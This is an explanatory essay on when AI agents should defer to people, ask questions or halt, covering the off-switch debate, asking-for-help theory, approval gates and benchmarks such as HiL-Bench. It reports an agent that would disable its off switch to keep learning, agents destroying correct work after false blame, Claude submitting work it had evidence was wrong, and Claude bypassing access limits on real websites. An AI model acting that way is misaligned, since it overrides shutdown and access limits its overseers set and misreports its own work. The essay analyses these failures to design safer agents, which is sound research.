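The essay *updated deference* argues that uncertainty may not keep an agent deferring to people, even if its initial probabilities are reasonable. An agent defers because a person knows something it does not, but it could learn that by watching or questioning people. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no further reason to defer. An agent that foresaw this would prefer to avoid being switched off now, finish learning, and then act on its final estimate, which nobody could correct if it were wrong.

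In the example with a value of 32, suppose the agent could disable its off switch and find out the sign of U, losing 2 in value by doing so. The agent would estimate this option at 30, compared with 26 for escalating. This is harmless if its model is correct, since the agent has only chosen a search that loses less value than asking. But with a faulty model, it learns the sign of something other than U and acts on that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. In their game, the person's decision is the only source of information, and they note that other sources could give the agent a reason to disable the switch.

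Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its uncertainty about the colour doesn't give it a reason to accept shutdown, because it can ask for the colour and then carry on. The post also includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the objection comes from.

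Russell replied that the AI in the example is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. An agent that starts with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously, ask permission and keep learning. Even if its starting beliefs excluded the exact truth but included something 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the best possible result, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Russell added that continuing to observe is also an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the agent has a reason to let people veto it.

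Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, and he expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule that people currently know how to write down. He agreed that a rule that got human values right would produce a safe system, but said that its designers still could not switch it off if they had made a mistake.

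According to the post, the main question is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. The inequality cannot settle this because it takes the agent's belief as given. Russell's reply is convincing for a small problem such as the two tables, where a designer can list the possibilities and include "something else", but it is harder to apply to everything a person might care about.

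Other proposals do not rely on uncertainty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks the agent's fixed goals so that no gain on the task can outweigh accepting correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result holds only if the agent already tries to serve the person, and describes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts changes to it. Carey favours systems whose obedience depends on one small, verified component instead of on all the agent's beliefs.

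### Asking in unfamiliar situations

An agent can also decide when to ask without assigning probabilities to what people want. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each one, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The agent never sees these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

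The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. This is a demanding standard, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's. The aim is that, as the number of steps, T, grows, both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero.

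The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

extra risk from copying the mentor's action in an earlier situation ≤ λ × distance between the two situations

Here λ is a constant that the agent does not need to know. The assumption is not enough by itself, because if the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls to zero, its regret approaches 1 in some environment. This means that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

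The proof constructs such an environment, in which situations are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the range is split into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss determines which of two actions is safe throughout. The other action is safe at the section's edges and riskiest in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, an answer in one section reveals nothing about the next, and the agent has to guess in any section where it has not asked.

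Suppose λ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. If there are 10,000 sections, the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 of them, and it picks the wrong action in about half of these. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

The proof works only if the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps. Such a number always exists if the share of steps at which the agent asks falls to zero. With fewer sections than questions, the agent could ask in every section. Adding sections makes each one narrower, which lowers its peak risk because local generalisation limits how fast the risk can rise. With a million sections, even an agent that was wrong at every step would have at least a 61% chance of survival.

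The agent can become self-sufficient if the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning that it belongs to a class the agent knows, with a finite VC dimension. A finite VC dimension limits how many situations the class can label in every possible way. The environment in the proof has no such limit as T grows, because the safe action in each section is independent of the others. The situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary can choose them freely, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

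The algorithm has two parts. In the first, the agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and shifts weight away from policies that disagree with the answers. It usually follows a policy picked at random according to these weights. The second part checks whether the current situation is familiar. Before acting, the agent looks at past situations in which this check led it to ask and the mentor took the action the agent now plans to take. If none is similar enough to the current one, the agent asks.

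The first part limits the number of mistakes and the second limits the harm from each. If one number is enough to describe a situation, mistakes grow roughly as T^(1/3) while the harm from each shrinks as T^(−2/3), so total regret shrinks as T^(−1/3). The share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks as T^(−1/6).

These rates worsen sharply as situations become more complex. With ten numbers per situation, the guaranteed share of questions shrinks as T^(−1/42), so a tenfold reduction takes 10^42 times as many steps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 10^22 and also proves that such an agent can earn nearly as much reward as its mentor while avoiding catastrophe. Both figures are worst-case bounds, and real agents may do better. But a language-model agent's situation takes far more than ten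 numbers to describe, so the theorems are more useful as evidence that the approach can work in principle than as an estimate of how many questions it would take.

The approach answers part of Carey's objection, because the agent asks when a situation is unfamiliar even if its confidence is high. The approach can still fail if the measure of similarity leaves out an important difference. For example, an agent may rate two customer tables as almost identical even though the payroll program reads from only one of them.

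### Approval rules that ignore confidence

A simpler safeguard is to require approval for every irreversible action, whatever the agent believes. Suppose an agent reports 97% confidence before each deletion, a wrong deletion loses 100, and a person always answers correctly for a fee of 6. If the agent is right 97% of the time, acting without approval has an expected loss of 3, so the rule loses an extra 3 per deletion. If the agent is right only 80% of the time, acting without approval has an expected loss of 20, so the rule saves 14. The rule is therefore better if the chance that the agent is overconfident in this way is above 3/17, or about 18%.

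The worse the possible error, the less doubt about the agent's confidence is needed to justify the rule. If a wrong deletion loses 1,000 and the agent reports 99.9% confidence but might be right only 95% of the time, the rule is better once the chance that the agent is overconfident exceeds about 10%.

In principle, the agent could include this doubt in its calculation. In the first example, an 18% chance of overconfidence lowers its average belief to 0.94, where acting and asking have equal expected loss under Chow's rule. But an agent with a faulty model is likely to misjudge the probability of the fault. A developer can estimate that probability from past outcomes. When there are too few outcomes, as is usual for rare and serious errors, the developer should use a fixed rule. For frequent, reversible actions with a good record, the calculation will usually work better than a fixed rule.

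In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent for defending computer networks that can take only reversible actions by itself, such as isolating an email, and needs a person's authorisation to wipe data. The agent must also supply a script to reverse each action it proposes, and it tests containment measures on a simulated copy of the network first.

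Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a gate of this kind in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In each of their 365 tasks, an agent whose work was already correct received a message blaming it for a problem. The agent could not access the facts that would have refuted the accusation, so it should have left the work alone and asked for evidence. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement existed for a website's security certificate, but removed the certificate's settings anyway and took the secure site offline.

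The researchers tried three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3:

| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent accepted the blame | Runs that damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Written instruction to require new evidence before undoing work | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Gate that closes only when the conversation shows warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

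The gate blocked destructive tool calls until the agent cited new evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time. It prevented more damage than the written instruction because it did not depend on the agent's judgement alone, even though the agent accepted the blame more often with the gate. Every accusation in the test was false, so the results do not show how often the gate would delay a justified repair.

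A rule also interrupts people with needless questions, and too many of these can lead them to approve actions without reading. The number of needless questions depends on how many of the agent's actions are irreversible and how well the developer has classified them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while fine ones are hard to maintain. The rule may also miss some irreversible actions. If it covers deleting a table but not overwriting it with an empty one, it leaves open the kind of route around the switch that Carey described.

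### When to halt

If an agent needs approval to act and nobody replies, it must choose between waiting and halting. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +40 or −100. Acting then has an expected value of −30, while asking a person who always decides correctly has an expected value of 20, or 14 after a fee of 6. If each hour of waiting loses 2 because the unfinished job blocks other work, and halting would unblock that work, halting is better once the expected wait exceeds seven hours. If the action instead has an 80% chance of being good, the limit is still seven hours, but beyond it the agent's own estimate favors acting. An approval rule would make the agent halt anyway, giving up an expected gain of 12 to guard against that estimate being wrong.

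Halting can be the best choice even when a person is available immediately. At even odds, a decision by someone who is wrong with probability e is worth 20 − 70e before subtracting the fee for asking. If that fee is 6, the agent should halt without asking when the person would be wrong more than 20% of the time.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor. Halting is always worth 0, while acting is worth at most 1 but can do unlimited harm. They prove that an agent that always acts the first time, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. Their algorithm acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and stops acting where past results show harm. If every situation is very unfamiliar, there is no safe way to learn, and they conclude that the agent should always halt. The drawback of halting is that the agent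 doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted.

Current agents do not reliably recognise when to stop. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was safe to complete, and the other differed in a single detail that meant the agent should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs, while acting at random would succeed in at most 25%. Newer models have come out since, but greater skill at completing tasks may not improve this ability, because the study found that the two were largely independent.

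Halting is worth 0 only if it leaves things as they were. An agent that stops after cancelling a flight leaves the traveller without one, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both copies unusable. The agent should therefore consider halting before the first irreversible step. After that step, it should compare the expected losses of finishing, reversing what it can, and getting help.

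## How current agents ask in tests and in use

Most tests of coding agents state every requirement and score only the finished work, so an agent that makes a lucky guess scores the same as one that checked. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (2026), by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, instead measures how well agents ask. Its tasks are designed so that an agent can hardly ever finish them without questioning a person.

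### Tasks that require questions

HiL-Bench contains 300 tasks. In half, the agent changes the code of a real software project, and in the other half, it turns a plain-English question into an SQL database query. The researchers started from tasks that models could already solve and added three to five blockers to each. A blocker is a missing, ambiguous or contradictory requirement that the agent must resolve to do the task correctly.

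Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request for "countries in the Middle East", which users would define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools when the schools listed are in the south. Many blockers become apparent only after the agent starts exploring the code or the database.

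The answer to each blocker had to be impossible to guess and absent from everything the agent could read. The researchers rejected blockers with a conventional answer, such as retrying a failed connection three times, because an experienced developer might guess it. They also checked that models passed each task at most 5% of the time when they had no way to ask, and that at least one model passed it about 90% of the time when given all the answers.

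The agent asks through a tool named ask_human, which uses a language model to compare the question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the exact answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". One question can resolve only one blocker, and a question that is too broad counts as irrelevant. In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions the tool accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones.

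In this design, searching cannot find the missing answer, so an agent that recognises a blocker should ask straight away, even if another lookup would take little effort. The test therefore mainly measures whether the agent notices that something is missing and realises that no file contains it.

The questions are also worth much more together than separately. An agent that resolves three of four blockers still fails the task, so a one-step rule would assign almost no value to the first question, as it did to a single lookup in the table example. Suppose a finished task gains 100, an agent with all four answers finishes 90% of the time, and each question subtracts 6. Asking all four then gains 90 − 24 = 66.

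### Ask-F1

Elfeki and colleagues score the questions themselves with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers and an agent asks five questions, three of which each resolve a different blocker. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4, and its Ask-F1 is 0.9 / 1.35, or 67%. Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. In the researchers' example, an agent asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers, so its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

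Ask-F1 implies a fee for each question, although it never states one. If every relevant question resolves a different blocker, the formula simplifies to

Ask-F1 = 2 × blockers resolved / (questions + blockers)

So one more question raises the score, on average, if its chance of resolving a new blocker is more than half the current score. The agent that scored 67% should ask again if that chance is above one in three, and the agent that scored 14.5% if it is above about 7%.

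The theory would set this threshold by comparing the fee with the loss that an answer could prevent. If a question has a fee of 6 and an unresolved blocker causes a loss of 100, the question is worth asking whenever it has more than a 6% chance of resolving a blocker. An agent that follows this rule would often lower its own Ask-F1. If each blocker were a separate loss of 100, even the 50 questions above would be worthwhile, because they would prevent losses of 400 for fees of 300. In HiL-Bench they would be wasted, because the fifth blocker would still make the task fail.

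### The results from April 2026

The researchers tested four models and reported pass@3, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of three attempts:

| Model and task type | Pass@3 with everything stated | Pass@3 when the model decides whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 19% | 1.0 |
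| GPT-5.4-Pro, SQL | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 29% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 53% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 36% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro, software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 38% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 42% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 28% | 4.7 |

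The models solved 64% to 91% of the tasks when the instructions were complete. When they had to decide whether to ask, the best results were 38% on SQL tasks and 12% on software tasks. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, although the tasks had nearly four blockers on average and each question could resolve only one.

The pass rates are much lower than the recall figures because an agent fails a task if it leaves even one blocker unresolved. If an agent resolves each of four blockers with probability 0.62, independently of the others, it resolves all four in 15% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 38% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 38% on SQL. The match is partly luck, since the same calculation predicts about 1% for GPT-5.4-Pro, which scored 17%. That gap may arise because resolved blockers cluster in the easier tasks.

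A language model then sorted more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause. The GPT models mostly failed because they acted on wrong beliefs. For example, when GPT-5.4 was asked to find badges for mentorship, it dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. An agent this sure of a wrong reading has no reason to ask, whatever its stopping rule.

Claude Opus 4.6 often failed in another way. On SQL tasks with the question tool available, 20 of its failures involved pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. In eight of them, it submitted its work despite explicit evidence that the work was wrong. Twenty cases are too few for a reliable rate, but better calibration alone would not fix such failures, because the agent had already found evidence that should have led it to ask or halt.

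### The ranking in December 2026

Scores have risen a great deal since April. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which ranks models on the test, had these results among others on 5 December 2026:

| Model | Score in December | Pass@3 in April |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 | – |
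| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3 | about 20 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 | about 4 |

The ranking's score is unlabelled, but it is almost certainly pass@3, because the figures correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300. Muse Wonder's 79.67, for instance, is 239 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6's 38.33 is 115. Averages of Ask-F1 scores would rarely match whole numbers of tasks. The margins of error for the top three models are more than four points either way, too wide to say which of them is best.

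Part of the rise since April comes from higher scores for the same models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gained about 15 points, while GPT-5.3-Codex hardly changed. Scale Labs probably changed the tasks, the scoring or the software that runs the models, but it does not explain the difference, and its commentary still lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, at 24%. Comparing 24% with 79.7% would therefore exaggerate the progress. Claude Fable 5.2's 39-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 in the December ranking is a better measure, if Scale Labs scored both models in the same way.

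Greater skill at the tasks can explain only part of that gap. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 80% of the tasks when it had all the information. A model that solved 100% with all the information but asked no better would score about 48 (38.3 / 0.8). Most of the improvement beyond that must come from finding more of the blockers or making better use of the answers.

However, an agent can score near 80 while often missing blockers. If it resolves each of a task's four blockers with probability 0.8 and makes no other mistakes, it finishes 41% of single attempts but 79% of tasks within three attempts. Allowing three attempts is reasonable in a test, where a failed query does no harm, but an agent in real use can't retry after deleting the wrong customer table.

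Pass@3 also does not penalize asking. An agent that asks 50 questions scores as well as one that asks four, so the ranking does not show whether the new models ask better questions or just more of them. Ask-F1 would help distinguish the two. But every task contains at least three blockers, so HiL-Bench never tests whether an agent can refrain from asking when nothing is missing.

The test conditions also favour asking. The instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should use the tool for anything it cannot resolve itself. Developers could also have trained on the 200 of the 300 tasks that are public. An agent that had learned all 200 would need to solve only 39 of the private tasks to reach the top score. Nothing in the ranking suggests that anyone has done this, but separate scores for the private tasks would show whether they had.

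### What changed the scores

Elfeki and colleagues showed that training can make a model better at asking questions. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward. The reward rose by 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and fell by 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also rose by the share of blockers the model had found.

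After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model had better precision, recall and pass@3 on 30 new tasks of that type. It also improved on the other type. For example, a model trained only on SQL asked better questions about software. The size of the gains is uncertain because each of the 30 test tasks counts for more than three percentage points. But training on either type improved results on the other, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of topics to ask about.

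The reward, like Ask-F1, penalizes questions that don't find a blocker. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in total, while a miss loses 0.1. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker. That threshold is the same whether a wrong guess would spoil a practice query or destroy a company's records.

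Instructions can also have a large effect. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in the harnesses that developers use, a harness being the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it instructions and tools. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of tasks within three attempts under its default instructions, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, solved 3%. In the ranking, where both models run in a research harness called SWE-agent, they score 39.7 and 41.7. The two sets of results may not cover the same tasks, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a model's place in the ranking is a poor guide to how it behaves in a product.

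Trinh and colleagues then gave the agents instructions on when and how to ask, and an extra tool for asking questions. The agents used this tool much more readily than the ones built into their harnesses, some of which discourage questions once the agent has started writing code. The best instructions raised Codex to 53% and Claude Code to 15%.

The two agents responded to different wording. Codex improved most with instructions that it must ask or it would fail, which raised its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt. The same wording added only 0.9 questions per attempt for Claude Code, which reached 12%.

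Claude Code responded more to the removal of an exception. The original instructions let an agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the code, and the stricter version stopped it from relying even on answers that the code implied. This change raised Claude Code's pass@3 by 22%. That must be a relative increase, of less than three percentage points, because its best result was 15%. The change made no difference for Codex, which was already asking about as often as it could.

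Under the theory, following the stricter instruction means assuming that a search has no chance of succeeding. That assumption is correct in HiL-Bench, where the researchers made sure that no search could succeed, but it would be a bad one for most work. In τ-bench, for example, agents could have settled about nine in ten of their doubts without asking anyone. If a lookup carries a penalty of 1 and a question a penalty of 6, an agent that asks when one lookup would have been enough incurs an unnecessary penalty of 5 each time. A developer who tunes an agent's instructions on HiL-Bench alone could end up with an agent that constantly interrupts people.

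### Noticing a gap but not its size

An agent can notice that something is missing and still ask too little. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* using MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of the problems, they could calculate exactly which missing facts a model needed and when it had enough to answer.

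Suppose an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is always enough to identify it, but no two of these facts are enough in every case. Sometimes one fact is enough, since an animal with gills must be the shark. Each problem comes in several versions with the same opening information but different answers, so a model cannot do well by always guessing the most likely one.

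In the logic problems, the researchers asked models how many facts were missing. The models wrongly answered that none were missing in only 0.6% of cases. But when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, their answers were too low more than four times as often as too high.

When the models did not know how many facts were missing, none chose the exact set more than 40% of the time with two missing, or more than 20% with three. Telling them the number raised these scores only modestly. The models could solve the same logic problems once they had the facts, so their failures came from what they asked and when they stopped.

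Stopping too soon did more harm than asking a poor first question, which mattered little if the model kept asking. For 12 of 14 models, conversations in which the first question missed but the second hit ended with enough information nearly as often as those in which the first hit, with a gap of at most five percentage points. When more facts were missing, the models that asked for longer did better.

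An agent that underestimates how much information it lacks can incur a large loss even if it otherwise follows the theory perfectly. Suppose four tables fit a description equally well, and two yes-or-no facts would identify the right one. An agent that thinks one fact is enough asks one question, which leaves two tables, and then picks one, certain that it is right. Its true expected loss is 50. A second question, with a fee of 6, would have reduced that loss to 0, but the agent sees no reason to ask it.

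The models included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are older than those at the top of the HiL-Bench ranking, so newer models may estimate the gap better. The problems are also tidier than most real requests. In all but the general-knowledge game, the model chose from a fixed list of facts, whereas an agent given a vague instruction has to think of the right question itself.

### Stakes, fees and the odds of finding an answer

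An agent that follows the theory asks more readily when an error would do more harm, when asking is less of a burden, or when a search is less likely to succeed. None of these tests varies any of these factors. In HiL-Bench, every failed task counts equally, questions affect pass@3 only through their answers, and searches for those answers always fail. Huang and colleagues note that they treat every question as equally burdensome, although real questions differ in effort, delay and risk.

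An agent can therefore score high with a very simple policy, such as asking about every gap. That policy is close to ideal in HiL-Bench, but it can be badly wrong when the fee for asking or the loss from an error is different. Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.8 that it is right, and the fee for asking is 6. By Chow's rule, it should ask only if an error would lose more than 30. It should therefore ask when a wrong deletion would lose 100, but not when a backup reduces the loss to 10.

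A test could give an agent the same ambiguous instruction twice, once with a backup and once without. An agent that asked both times, or neither time, would not be responding to the stakes. Researchers could also vary how disruptive a question would be, by telling the agent that the person is free or is in the middle of an emergency. To vary the chance that a search would succeed, they could hide the answers to some HiL-Bench blockers in a file and leave the other blockers unchanged. The strict instruction that helped Claude Code would then lead to needless questions about the blockers whose answers were in the file.

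Some of the experiments described earlier varied a cost, but in narrower settings. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju stated in the prompt what an error would cost, and Dong and colleagues changed the question fee for agents built to calculate each question's value. Neither experiment shows what an ordinary coding agent does when the stakes change and nobody states them as a number.

### Questions from Claude Code in everyday use

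Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use agents outside tests. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions between late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on more complex tasks, but the increase was smaller.

The pattern fits an agent that asks more when it is less certain, but it also fits one that asks at random moments during longer jobs. Complex tasks offer more chances for something to be missing. A task's complexity also doesn't show how much is at stake, since even a one-line command can delete a database. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it stops.

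Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons why it stopped and why people interrupted it:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test output or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
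| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Of Claude's stops, 48% were to offer a choice or clarify a request. These mostly depend on what the person wants, which a search often cannot settle, so stopping to ask fits the theory. The interruptions are harder to interpret. When a user interrupts to supply missing context, Claude may have failed to ask for something it needed. But if the correction took the user a few seconds, acting first may have been the better choice.

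As people gained experience with Claude Code, they let it work without approval more often but also interrupted it more. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns (stretches of work by Claude between user messages) for users with about ten sessions to around 9% for more experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

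If that is right, an agent has less need to ask when a user is watching, because the user can catch a wrong guess early and limit the harm. But the case for acting first depends heavily on how many errors users missed, which the figures do not show. The trend may also have other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who trusted the agent from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions.

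The approval figures also date from when Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now reviews actions instead on most plans. It allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and when it blocks one, Claude looks for another route. Anthropic reports that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in its tests. The check should reduce the approvals that people give out of habit, but it doesn't help when an agent has misunderstood the user and is about to take a safe action the user doesn't want.

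### How often a mistake would be permanent

Anthropic's usage study also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies and developers had built on Claude. About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

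At that rate, requiring approval for every irreversible action would produce about one request per 125 actions. With a fee of 6, this would average about 0.05 per action, compared with 6 if a person had to approve every action. But the rate may be misleading for any particular agent. The sample counts individual calls, so long coding jobs with many small edits weigh heavily in it, and software work made up nearly half of the total. An agent that answers customers' emails could take an irreversible action every few minutes.

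People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. These figures compare tasks by complexity, not risk, so they don't show that people paid least attention where the stakes were highest. Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of each call from 1 to 10 but counted clarifying questions only in Claude Code, so the study cannot show whether agents ask more often before risky actions.

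Claude made all of these classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking most of the underlying records. In the records they could check, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower than 80% and 73%. Some of the riskiest calls seem to have been tests with no real consequences. The study covers one company's models, and it predates every model in the top half of the HiL-Bench ranking.

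### Working around a restriction

An agent that meets a barrier can look for another way, ask a human, or stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude carried on when it should not have. It got around limits on its access to data and websites, and sometimes took actions on real sites, including those of US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year.

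In the theory, a restriction is evidence about what its owner wants. Suppose that 90% of owners who would object to an agent's access restrict it, compared with 5% of those who would not mind. A restriction then has a likelihood ratio of 18, so an agent that saw a 10% chance that the owner would object should raise its estimate to 67% when it finds one.

Suppose also that access gains 20 if the owner doesn't mind and loses 100 if they do. Without the restriction, the agent believes there is a 10% chance that the owner minds, so going ahead has an expected gain of 8. With the restriction, going ahead has an expected loss of 60, and asking an owner who always answers correctly has an expected gain of only 0.7 after a fee of 6, so halting is almost as good as asking. An agent that treats the restriction as only a technical obstacle keeps its estimate at 10%, so going ahead still looks worthwhile.

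These cases do not show how often Claude makes this mistake, because that would require also counting the times it met a restriction and stopped. They also do not show why it carried on. It may have misjudged what the owners wanted or given too much weight to finishing the task. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. That safeguard works whatever the agent believes, but it also means those evaluations cannot show whether a newer model would stop at a restriction on a real website.

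## When in a task a question is worth asking

An agent can start work on a guess and ask later, but by then it may have built a lot on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta et al., 2026) models this loss and measures how fast answers lose their value.

### How much work already depends on the guess

In the model, commitment, C(t), is the share of an agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information. It puts an upper limit on what an answer can be worth:

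value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

If an agent cannot undo the actions that relied on its guess, a later answer is worth less because it can improve only the actions that remain. Its value may fall even faster if the agent has trouble fitting the answer to the work it has already done.

It makes more sense to define C as the share of the task's answer-dependent work that the agent has already done than as the share of its actions so far that depend on the answer. Under the second definition, if an agent's first two actions depend on the answer, C is 1 and the answer would be worthless, even with 18 steps to go. If the next ten actions don't depend on the answer, C falls to 1/6 and the answer would regain most of its value.

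Suppose a person asks for a report on "last quarter", and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance they mean the calendar quarter and a 40% chance they mean the fiscal one. Reporting on the wrong quarter would mean a loss of 100, so an answer at the start is worth 40, the expected loss if the agent assumes the calendar quarter. All 20 steps of the report depend on which quarter the person meant. The agent is equally unsure which of two databases to use, and the wrong choice would mean the same loss, but only the last ten steps depend on the database.

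| Steps done | Most that an answer about the quarter can be worth | Most that an answer about the database can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 15 | 10 | 20 |
| 18 | 4 | 8 |

With a question fee of 6, asking about the quarter cannot be worthwhile once the agent has done 17 steps, but asking about the database still can be after 18.

The limit holds only for work that the agent cannot redo. If it can redo each step for a loss of 1, then after ten steps an answer about the quarter is worth 0.4 × (100 − 10) = 36, well above the 20 in the table. The model therefore suits actions like sending emails or deleting database tables better than writing drafts or code.

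### Supplying the answer partway through

Gulati and colleagues expected an answer about a missing goal to lose value fastest as a task proceeds, because the goal shapes every later step, and an answer about a missing input to lose value more slowly. They tested this on 84 task variants from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which were made by removing information from complete tasks. A variant may lack its goal (what to produce), an input (where the data is), a constraint (a rule or threshold) or context. The tasks come from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (tool use), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repair).

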